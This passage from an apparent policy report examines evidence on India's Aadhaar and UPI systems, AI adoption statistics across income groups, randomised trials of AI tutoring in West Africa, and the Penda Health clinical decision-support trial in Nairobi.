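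Shashwat Alok, Pulak Ghosh and colleagues used this approach in a 2024 study of consumer lending. They found that UPI increased lending to people with no borrowing history by about 4 percent and to people with poor credit scores by about 8 percent, without an increase in defaults. Lending probably grew because digital payments give people such as street vendors a record of their sales to show lenders. Tamanna Singh Dubey and Amiyatosh Purnanandam used similar variation between districts and found that household incomes grew faster where UPI spread earlier, especially for the self-employed.

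The weakness of both studies is that 2016 was an unusual year. In November the government abruptly cancelled most of the country's banknotes, and a new mobile operator, Jio, had just made data extremely cheap. Either event could have affected districts differently depending on which banks they had. The studies adjust for such differences, but this leaves more doubt than random assignment would. The finding on credit is easier to accept than the one on income, because the link from payment records to loans is direct.

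Sergey Sarkisyan found that smaller Brazilian banks gained deposits relative to large ones after Pix arrived. A large bank's network became less of a reason to keep money there once customers could pay anyone from any bank. This is an effect on competition and doesn't show whether poor Brazilians became better off.

The most popular claim about India's systems is that they delivered almost five decades of progress in less than one. It comes from a 2019 paper by Derryl D'Silva and colleagues, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. World Bank surveys had found that the share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 80 percent in 2017. Account ownership is generally higher in richer countries, and the economists used this relationship to estimate that India would have needed 47 years to reach 80 percent through economic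 growth alone.

The 47-year figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. A country that must become ten times richer needs 47 years at 5 percent annual growth, but 34 at 7 percent. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of Aadhaar from that of the government's campaign, starting in 2014, to get banks to open free accounts for everyone. Account ownership also measures reach rather than use. In the 2017 survey, nearly half of Indian accounts had seen no deposit or withdrawal in the past year. India clearly did far better on account ownership than its income would predict, but the 47-year figure applies only to that indicator and does not measure development in general.

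### Where AI differs

A payment system follows fixed rules. If the PIN is correct and the account holds enough money, the payment should go through, and the same request would get the same treatment tomorrow. A language model produces a probable answer, which may differ from one day to the next for the same question and can be wrong even when it is fluently written.

Aadhaar is closer to AI in this respect than UPI is. The UIDAI's computers score how similar two fingerprints are and accept a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine people, including labourers whose fingertips have worn smooth. If 1 percent of checks wrongly failed, 100 million checks a day would produce a million wrongful failures, and an AI service with the same volume and error rate would give a million wrong answers. Someone rejected by the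 scanner at a ration shop knows it and can try another finger or complain, but someone who gets bad advice about a fever may not find out until it is too late, if at all.

UPI won trust partly because users could easily check for themselves that a payment had worked. A vegetable seller can see that 120 rupees have arrived before the customer walks away. A farmer who follows a chatbot's advice on fertiliser waits months for the harvest, and even then can't tell whether the advice or the rain made the difference. Users of an advice service therefore need someone else to test it for them.

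Some AI work is easy to check, however. The World Bank cites a study in which generative AI digitised large printed tables at one-fiftieth of the usual cost of outsourcing. Structural errors appeared in 0.35 percent of the tables, compared with 61.4 percent under the older method. A clerk can check any of those tables against the original page. For back-office tasks like this one, the comparison with payment systems is fairly sound.

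The costs of UPI and AI differ less than people often suppose. Users pay nothing for UPI, but in 2022 the Reserve Bank estimated that banks, apps and NPCI together spent about 2 rupees to process a typical shop payment of 800 rupees. Nilekani's target for AI is lower, at one rupee per transaction. However, the cost of AI varies far more. Every payment needs much the same few short messages, while a long conversation with a large model can cost many times as much as translating a single sentence.

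UPI also has a source of income that most AI services lack. In September 2026 the government announced a fee of 0.4 percent on payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees, so a shop that received 5,000 rupees would pay 20. *UPI over Rs 2,000 gets 0.4% MDR* (The Pioneer, 2026) gave the start date as 15 October. *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* (Mondal, 2026) reported that merchants who take up to 100,000 rupees a month through UPI codes would be exempt. On 1 December the newspaper Punjabi Jagran was still asking in a headline when the fee would apply.

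ANI's *UPI MDR* (2026) reports that the government wants the money for cybersecurity and infrastructure. So even a very successful public system needed a new source of funds after ten years. A payment system can take a small cut of transactions and exempt small traders. But an AI conversation about crop disease or homework has no transaction to take a cut from, so somebody has to pay for it separately.

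Ownership is another difference. The Indian government controls Aadhaar, Indian banks own NPCI, and Brazil's central bank owns Pix, so no foreign company can withdraw these systems or change how they work. A ministry that builds a health line on a model rented from a foreign company has no such protection. It could switch to an open-weight model on domestic machines, but it would have to find chips and engineers.

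### AI built on top of identity and payments

AI can benefit from these systems even if it doesn't resemble them. According to the World Bank, governments cite the quality and availability of data more often than any other barrier to using AI. Shared identity numbers and data exchange let agencies connect records that are now separate. With digital payments as well, an AI system could confirm a citizen's identity, check several registers to see whether she qualifies for a grant, and send the money. Today it might only draft a recommendation for a clerk.

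The countries that might gain most from this are the least prepared for it. In a World Bank survey of governments, lower-income economies were less likely than richer ones to have any AI project that used digital identity, data exchange or digital payments. The survey covered only 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies and 33 richer ones, and it can't show whether the poorer governments lacked the infrastructure, lacked AI projects, or had both but hadn't connected them. But it does suggest that India is a poor guide to what a typical low-income country could do next year, because India spent more than a decade building Aadhaar and UPI before it began to add AI.

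Linked records can also pass old mistakes on to new systems. The World Bank warns that administrative data reflect how offices work as well as what is happening in the world. In Jharkhand's sales records, a family turned away after a failed scan looks the same as one that didn't need rice that month. A model trained on those records to predict demand for food could recommend sending less grain to the places where the most people had been turned away.

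The risk will grow if software begins to act for people. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* that UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, expects citizens to delegate identity checks to AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves. Mishra says Aadhaar is preparing for this. Agents could help someone who can't read a form. However, an agent that can move money can also send it to the wrong place, so the system needs clear limits on what each agent may do and a log that an auditor can follow.

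### Could AI itself be public infrastructure?

Some advocates want governments to provide AI the way they provide identity and payments, as a common base that anyone can build on. How well this would work depends on which layer of AI governments share.

Data is the part of AI best suited to being a shared public resource like digital identity and payment systems. Many developers can use the same collection of recorded Hausa speech without depleting it, but private firms have little reason to pay for one if their rivals will benefit too. The World Bank argues that governments may be the only bodies with both the mandate and the incentive to produce good data in neglected languages. Many governments already hold court records, land registers and policy documents that they could digitise. India's Bhashini, a public platform for translation and speech in Indian languages, is an early attempt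 to share language data.

Computing power is much harder to share freely. A chip processing one user's question can't process another's at the same time, so a government that offers free or subsidised computing has to ration it, and well-connected firms may get access first. The World Bank describes a case in Indonesia in which officials took kickbacks to rig the tender for a temporary national data centre, costing the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah.

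A publicly owned model presents a different problem, because a language model can fall behind in one or two years, whereas the basic design of UPI has lasted ten. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION project set out to train models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, but switched to customising existing open models as better ones appeared. The World Bank presents the switch as sensible, and notes that the modest early investment had kept Singapore's options open. A government that had spent most of its AI budget on the first version would have found it harder to switch.

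Governments could also adopt a common standard for AI like the one that made UPI open, which lets customers switch suppliers. Agencies could require every AI service to connect to models through the same interface, which would let agencies replace one model with another. This would help, but less than a common standard helps with payments, because a transfer of 120 rupees is the same whichever app sends it, whereas two models can give different answers to the same question about a drug dose. Each time an agency switches models, it has to test the service again in every language it offers.

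Shared tests may therefore be as valuable as shared models. A public set of several thousand questions on local crops, illnesses and laws, with answers agreed by experts, would let a small ministry compare suppliers without employing its own researchers. Keeping some of the questions secret would stop developers from training their models to pass. The tests would need continual updating because drugs, laws and models all change, and the World Bank advises governments to treat AI as a running cost with a permanent team. It also observes that national models and computing centres attract political attention more easily than better data and capable staff, so the most useful parts of a public AI system may be the hardest to fund.

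## What surveys and usage records show about who uses AI

ChatGPT spread to developing countries unusually fast. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its web traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries, and by March 2024 India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia were among its five largest sources of traffic, according to the World Bank. The internet reached 3 percent of people in developing countries six years after it reached that share in rich ones, while the delay for ChatGPT was five months.

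Yet most people in those countries did not use it. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries had. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group and 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income one. Both sets of figures can be true because middle-income countries have about 6 billion people and high-income countries about 1.4 billion. If the two groups generate equal traffic, high-income countries generate roughly four times as much per person.

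The percentages also leave out everyone offline. In a low-income country where a quarter of people use the internet, 0.7 percent of internet users would be fewer than one person in 500.

All these numbers are rough, though the ranking of the country groups is much more reliable than any single figure. They are based on data from Semrush, a firm that tracks web traffic, and are counts of internet addresses or devices, so someone with a phone and an office computer may be counted twice. They also leave out most use in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. And they are hard to reconcile with the five-month delay. If 3 percent of people in developing countries were using ChatGPT by mid-2023, then 5 or 6 percent of internet users two years later would mean almost no growth, since about a third of people there are offline.

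Part of the gap in AI use between high-income and low-income countries reflects the kind of work people do, because chatbots are more useful to an accountant than to a bricklayer. But this can't explain most of it. An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the share of jobs that AI could automate or assist was only three times as high.

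### What the AI companies count

AI companies publish more recent figures, though each measures something different. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts its own records of device activity for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put use at 27.5 percent in the Global North (broadly, rich countries) and 15.4 percent in the Global South (broadly, developing countries). By the second quarter the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to a September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9.

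The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, which Microsoft describes as a widening gap. In relative terms the gap barely changed, because use rose by about a quarter in both groups. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end.

Much of the difference between the North and the South comes from people without internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing Microsoft's usage rates by these shares suggests that roughly 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use generative AI. This gap is far smaller than the one in the ChatGPT data. Microsoft's figures are a year newer and cover every product, including the domestic ones that people in China use. But Microsoft counts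 someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day, and its estimates depend heavily on adjustments where most people go online only by phone.

Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, measures the amount of Claude use in each country rather than the number of users. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Anthropic also found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tended to have 0.7 percent higher use. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

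Anthropic (2026) reports that the top 20 countries' share of Claude use, adjusted for population, has since risen from 45 to 48 percent, even though use became more equal across American states. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its records probably exaggerate the gap between countries in everyday chatbot use.

OpenAI's own figures look more encouraging, but they are growth rates, which can be high in countries that start near zero even as those countries fall further behind. In September 2025, when it published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by its economists and academic colleagues, OpenAI said that by May of that year adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A country where use rises from 0.5 to 1 percent has doubled its use, but the gap between it and a country that goes from 20 to 25 percent has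 widened.

### Which firms use AI

The World Bank's Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption covered 3,813 firms in six developing countries (1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan) and 392 in the United States. The table gives the percentage of firms that used each kind of AI. The column for the six countries is a simple average, so Jordan counts as much as India.

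| Firm size and type of AI | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers: chatbot | 17% | 24% |
| 5–19 workers: AI agents or automated processes | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers: chatbot | 27% | 51% |
| 20 or more workers: AI agents or automated processes | 14% | 42% |
| All firms: chatbot | 20% | 34% |
| All firms: AI agents or automated processes | 10% | 24% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in using AI. The gap is large among bigger firms, and widest for uses that require a company to change how it works. This fits an older pattern in which technologies reach poorer countries quickly but firms there use them less intensively.

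The same survey also found that fewer than 5 percent of firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI in 2022, but about 40 percent did by 2025, which matched the American rate. The survey asked firms when they first used any AI technology, so the 2025 figure can include firms that tried one tool and gave it up.

Firms with better management practices than the median were about 17 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI. Exporters and firms that had recently introduced new products or spent money on research were also more likely to have adopted it. AI use was only weakly linked to productivity. The World Bank estimates that a firm with twice another's output per worker was only about one percentage point more likely to use AI.

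Even among Nigerian firms that kept their books mainly by hand, 21 percent used some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone.

Firms that had not adopted AI mostly cited a lack of knowledge and high costs. Training and demonstrations could help with the lack of knowledge. The concern about cost is harder to interpret because basic chatbots are often free. Managers may have been thinking of customised software, or may not have known about the free versions.

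These findings describe a small part of the economy. The survey covered formal firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and services, so it excluded a woman who farms two acres or sells tomatoes by the road. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. None of the six countries surveyed is a low-income country.

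An even more selective survey produced a similar figure. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, surveyed more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries in June 2025, and about 40 percent of those in emerging markets reported some use of AI, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. All the companies had backing from the corporation or from a fund it invests in, so the results are useful for learning what ambitious, well-financed firms do but don't represent the typical workshop.

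### What holds governments back

The World Bank's survey of governments found that the main barriers to using AI in services that deal directly with citizens, such as screening in a clinic, were skills, connectivity and support for local languages, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries. For internal administrative work, officials most often cited the quality and availability of data.

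A tax office in the capital probably already has electricity and an internet connection, so it can plan to start by cleaning up its records. A rural clinic has to wait for a network that the health ministry does not control, or use a tool that works offline. However, the survey records what officials believe, and those who have never tried to deploy AI may not yet know their office's worst problem.

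Governments at every income level commonly have computerised management systems, but AI is much rarer. Few governments in low- and lower-middle-income countries have bought licences for generative AI or issued guidelines on it. Some of their staff presumably use chatbots through personal accounts, which official records would not show. Without guidelines, a civil servant might paste a citizen's medical details into a foreign chatbot without breaking any written rule.

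### Who is left out

Many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and in low-income countries many have no phone at all. This limits who can use an ordinary chatbot even where there is a signal. Voice services such as Ask Viamo Anything don't require a smartphone, and people who can't read can use them. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counts more than 700 million adults without basic literacy, nearly two-thirds of them women.

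The GSMA, the association of mobile operators, estimated in 2025 that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet. The gap seems to have closed among ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's study, which sorted users by first name, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in mid-2025. But these figures are worldwide, so they could hide a wide gap in India or Nigeria, and they cover only people who already have access.

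Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from. Better models may be reducing this problem in parts of Asia. Twelve of the 15 countries where use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 were Asian, including Laos, where it grew 31 percent. Microsoft attributes the surge partly to improvements in local languages, and notes that use in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. The timing suggests that better language support increases use, but South Korea is rich and well connected, and better Chichewa would do less for Malawians who have no smartphone.

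In India, price is hardly a barrier to using AI anymore for people with a good phone. In July 2025 the mobile operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service. That autumn its rival Jio began giving away 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan to customers on unlimited 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25. OpenAI then made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, free for a year to Indians who signed up from 4 November.

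These offers mostly help people already fairly well placed to use AI. The Jio offer, for example, is no use to someone with a basic phone. The offers also make user numbers harder to interpret. Airtel's 360 million is the number of people who could claim a subscription, and far fewer will have activated one and kept using it. The first free years of ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026. The share of users who then pay will be better evidence of how much users value the service than the number who signed up, although poor users may value it and be unable to afford it.

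### Why use does not show benefit

Usage records don't show whether AI made anyone better off. The World Bank acknowledges that its adoption data cannot separate casual use from use that makes workers or firms more capable. In OpenAI's study, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages on consumer plans in mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work. Some of those messages were surely valuable, for instance to a parent asking about a child's fever or a student stuck on algebra, but counting messages doesn't distinguish correct answers from dangerous ones.

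Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is misleading, because the adopters were often better run to begin with. The same tool can also help some users and not others, as researchers found with an AI business adviser in Kenya.

Evidence from rich countries is another reason for caution. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 percent of firms had adopted AI, but its effects on jobs and productivity were still small. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the effects may have grown since. Still, AI seems unlikely to have already done more in the six developing countries, where on average only about a fifth of the surveyed firms used chatbots.

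Low usage figures can understate how many people AI reaches. For example, a farmer may plant a week later because of an AI rainfall forecast she heard in a recorded phone message. If she has never used a chatbot, these counts don't include her. Governments in lower-income countries rely mainly on this kind of predictive AI, so chatbot statistics miss many of the people an applied AI strategy is meant to reach.

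## Trials of AI tutoring and teacher support in schools

Schools provide some of the clearest evidence on whether generative AI helps people in lower-income countries, because researchers can run randomised trials there and measure learning with tests.

### Three trials in West Africa

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Rori, a maths tutor that pupils text on WhatsApp, in 11 schools in Ghana. The schools are run by Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school English programme in Nigeria for the World Bank. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) gives the results of the newest of the three trials, on which Google worked with the education group Fab AI in Sierra Leone.

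| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and tool | Maths, Rori | English, Microsoft Copilot | Maths, Google Gemini |
| Pupils analysed | 477 | About 650 | 1,423 |
| Planned use | One hour a week, February to August 2023 | Twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024 | 90 minutes a week for eight weeks in late 2025 |
| Comparison group | Usual classes and study hall | Usual classes, no after-school sessions | Usual maths lessons for the same number of hours |
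| Effect size (standard deviations) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

These gains are large for an education programme. The median effect in randomised education trials across low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10 standard deviations, according to a review that De Simone and colleagues cite.

Rori has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who struggles gets a hint, then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type, so pupils can answer and ask questions in their own words. On a 35-question test, pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 points and those without it by 2.12.

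That result is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole schools, five to Rori and six to the comparison group, but their statistical test treats pupils as if each had been randomly assigned separately. One excellent maths teacher at a Rori school could account for part of the difference. About 30 percent of the Rori pupils who took the first test missed the second, compared with 20 percent of the comparison pupils. One of the lead authors worked for Rising Academies.

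In Nigeria, pairs of pupils at nine state schools in Benin City shared a computer and worked with Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt designed to make the chatbot act as a tutor, and kept pupils on task. Participants scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which is reassuring because the exam covered much more than the programme did. The trial's headline effect of 0.31 standard deviations is less useful because it is partly based on questions about AI and digital skills.

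The trial's weak point is that many pupils missed the final test. Only 64 percent of those who won a place took it, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. The effect stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for this, but leaving out one school with a third of the sample halved the headline effect to 0.16 and made it only marginally significant.

In Sierra Leone, researchers randomised 48 classes within 12 schools. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions and gives hints, in half of their weekly maths lessons. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and score the tests. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

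Stronger pupils gained more. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. In Nigeria, pupils with better grades or from better-off homes also gained more. AI tutoring could therefore raise average scores while doing little for the pupils furthest behind.

### How much of the gain came from AI

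Pupils in Ghana got up to an extra hour of maths practice a week, and those in Nigeria got up to 18 hours of supervised English. The comparison groups got no such extra time, and some of those pupils might have learned just as much from an hour with a good workbook. De Simone and colleagues doubt that added time explains their result, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. They may be right, but their trial didn't test this, because no group got the extra sessions without the chatbot.

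The Sierra Leone trial is more informative because both groups had the same amount of maths and their teachers had the same training. But the Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson structure. The devices probably made little difference by themselves. IIES's *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025) describes a review that found that handing out laptops or tablets without changing the teaching rarely improves learning. The lesson structure is harder to rule out as a cause. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to give other classes the same structured pair work with printed exercises.

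*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, compared AI with human tutoring in a trial of 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. All the pupils got help by online chat. Those who had support from Google's model solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had human tutors alone. The AI was therefore at least as good as the tutors, but the sample was very small and the trial took place in a rich country.

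Remote tutoring by people does not always improve learning, so AI tutoring may not need large effects to match it. During the 2020 school closures in Sierra Leone, teachers phoned primary pupils to tutor them. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning* reports that the calls had no effect on maths or language scores in a trial with 4,399 pupils.

Older software has also produced gains as large as those from chatbots. In a 2019 Indian trial that De Simone and colleagues cite, an after-school programme with personalised software raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations and Hindi scores by 0.23 in four and a half months. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at the right level of difficulty, whatever the technology. Generative AI's main advantage may be that it's cheaper to set up, because nobody has to write thousands of graded questions first.

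### Turning test scores into years of learning

Press releases and policy papers often express these effects as years of learning. Researchers get this figure by dividing the effect size by the amount pupils normally gain in a year. De Simone and colleagues equate their English gain of 0.24 with 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling, which implies a normal gain of 0.16 a year (0.24 ÷ 1.5). The World Bank elsewhere uses a rate of about 0.21. The answer changes a great deal with the assumption:

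| Assumed normal gain per year | Years of learning from a gain of 0.24 |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.21 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 |

The same improvement appears to translate into more years of learning where pupils normally learn less in a year. Researchers also use different rates to convert effect sizes into years. Henkel and colleagues describe Rori's effect size of 0.36 as roughly one extra year, but they equate another programme's 0.28 with 1.5 years. At that rate, Rori's effect would be 1.9 years. Effect sizes are therefore a safer basis for comparing programmes.

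The Nigerian pupils did better on a test taken just after the six-week programme, but they didn't cover a year and a half of the curriculum in that time. Some of the gain may since have faded. The researchers predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions. At the top of that range, an average pupil would move into the top 2 percent. The prediction assumes that later hours with the chatbot help as much as early ones, which a six-week trial can't establish.

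The World Bank's average for AI tutoring is much lower, at 0.12 standard deviations, or a little over half a year of learning at the Bank's conversion rate. The average covers 17 estimates from six studies, all published before the Sierra Leone trial. Several are close to zero, including those for reading comprehension in the United States and story comprehension in China. Six of the 17 come from an American programme that alternates human tutors with computer practice, so the average is a poor guide to what a chatbot would do in Ghana. The Bank also warns that published results from a few small pilots may overstate the typical effect.

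### When a chatbot weakens learning

A chatbot can also do the work that pupils need to do themselves. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI.

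Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI but scored 17 percent worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems, but their test scores were close to those of pupils without AI. The hints therefore reduced the harm but produced no measurable gain in test scores. Practice scores are a bad way to judge a tutor because they partly measure the chatbot's ability.

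The World Bank estimates the loss from the ordinary chatbot at 0.09 standard deviations, which is small compared with the gains in West Africa. But the experiment had only four sessions, and pupils who rely on a chatbot for years might lose more.

A longer 2026 study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12, described by the World Bank, found that homework scores rose by 18 percent and monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent in the six months after pupils first used AI. Exam scores fell less among pupils who kept spending as much time on homework. Pupils chose when to start using AI, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the drop. Early adopters later recovered some of the loss, and pupils who started later did not see as large a drop.

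Better design and instruction can probably prevent much of this. In two other 2026 studies that the Bank cites, students scored higher on exams after researchers taught them to use AI as a tutor rather than a source of answers. In the Sierra Leone trial, only 5 percent of conversations (by volume) were mainly attempts to get direct answers, but Google had locked the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning. A ministry can do the same on school tablets, but it can't stop students from using an ordinary chatbot at home.

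### An assistant for teachers

Another approach is to give the chatbot to teachers, who are better able than pupils to notice a bad answer. Teachers in Sierra Leone can ask questions through TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp assistant. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers and head teachers sent to the assistant over 17 months. More than two-thirds were requests for facts or explanations, and 11 percent were for help with lesson plans or assessments.

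The typical teacher opened the tool about once a month and asked three questions. About 70 percent of teachers were active in their first month, but only about 25 percent were by the seventeenth. These figures exclude anyone who never sent a question after their training day.

By 2024, a thousand of the assistant's answers cost $0.30, including data and computing, while the data alone for a thousand web pages cost $2.41. When 25 teachers from various countries rated answers without knowing the source, they found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the assistant's answers and 31 percent of the web results.

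Björkegren and colleagues did not test pupils, so none of these results concern learning. A teacher who gets a clear explanation of fractions may teach a better lesson, or may only save time. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot of WhatsApp training for teachers in Cameroon. The pilot had only 14 participants and also measured use, not pupils' results.

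### Cost compared with other programmes

Henkel and colleagues put the cost of Rori at about $5 per pupil per year, but this is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of adding one more pupil once the system is running. The Nigerian programme cost $48 per pupil in total, with a marginal cost of about $9. At the total cost, $100 covered about two pupils and bought a combined improvement in English of 0.5 standard deviations. At the marginal cost, $100 would buy 2.6 standard deviations. A comparison that uses marginal cost for AI and total cost for the alternatives will therefore favour AI.

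The strongest alternatives, teaching at the right level and structured pedagogy, need no AI. In teaching at the right level, schools group children by what they already know instead of by age. Indian trials found that this produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, according to Henkel and colleagues. Structured pedagogy gives teachers detailed lesson plans, matching materials and coaching. De Simone and colleagues say their programme had more than twice the effect of structured pedagogy, but they are comparing a six-week pilot for volunteers with programmes that usually last a whole school year.

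They also estimate that the Nigerian programme's benefits were 161 to 260 times its cost, compared with 8 to 156 times for other programmes in poorer countries. They assume that the gain in English raises wages by 14 percent throughout a 40-year career, using Kenyan data on how test scores affect pay. If half of the gain faded, the ratio would fall to between 80 and 130, within the range of the other programmes. AI tutoring therefore looks competitive with the best alternatives, but nobody has shown that it is better, and none of the three West African trials compared it with teaching at the right level or structured pedagogy.

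### From a supervised trial to a national programme

In 2020, only 34 percent of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8 percent had internet access, according to Björkegren and colleagues. Among primary schools, the figures were 6 percent and 1 percent. But 86 percent of schools were within range of a mobile signal. Text-based tools suit these conditions much better than web pages because an average chatbot answer used 0.8 kilobytes of data, compared with about 2,500 kilobytes for an average web page.

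Families can't easily supply the missing equipment. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023) reports that 71 percent of Sierra Leonean households had a mobile phone. Many pupils had no device of their own, which is one reason the developers of TheTeacher.AI built it for teachers.

The trials also had support that a national programme would struggle to provide. In Sierra Leone, each of the 12 schools had a full-time monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. In a larger programme, every school would need a monitor or teachers with time to do this work. The Nigerian trial used schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures were still common. Only 52 percent of eligible pupils asked to take part.

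Without this support, fewer pupils would probably use the tools. Google estimates that pupils who completed the planned 12 hours gained 0.38 standard deviations. Since 69 percent of pupils did so, the average effect was about 0.26 (0.69 × 0.38). If only 20 percent had completed the hours, the average would have been about 0.08. Google notes that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5 percent, and at that rate the average gain would be 0.02.

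The effect could also be smaller where pupils don't learn in English, which is the official language of all three countries and the one current models handle best.

Cost is another obstacle. The Nigerian team estimates that a full year of its programme would cost $124 a pupil, almost a quarter of Sierra Leone's income per person in 2021. Sierra Leone could offer the WhatsApp assistant to teachers in most schools for far less, but nobody has shown that it helps pupils learn. Gemini lessons raised scores, but they need devices, power and a connection that most schools lack. Rori needs only basic phones and a weak signal, and it has raised scores in one trial, so it is the best candidate for a test in several hundred ordinary state schools.

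## Trials of AI in clinics, screening and health advice

The effects of AI are harder to measure in clinics than in schools. Researchers can test every pupil, but most patients at an ordinary clinic recover whether or not their treatment was ideal, so a tool can improve care without visibly changing patients' health. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the tool checks a clinician's decisions, reads X-rays and eye photographs, or advises patients directly.

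### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost private clinics in Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who isn't a doctor but has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the computer system where officers record each visit. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The reply takes about three seconds and appears as a coloured signal. Green means the model found no problem, and yellow marks a comment that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer always makes the final decision.

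*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025, when a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The figures imply that these clinicians still made about 49 treatment errors in every 100 visits, compared with about 57 for those without the tool.

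The tool did little until Penda's managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group, where the software ran silently in the background.

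Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8 percent said they were no better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

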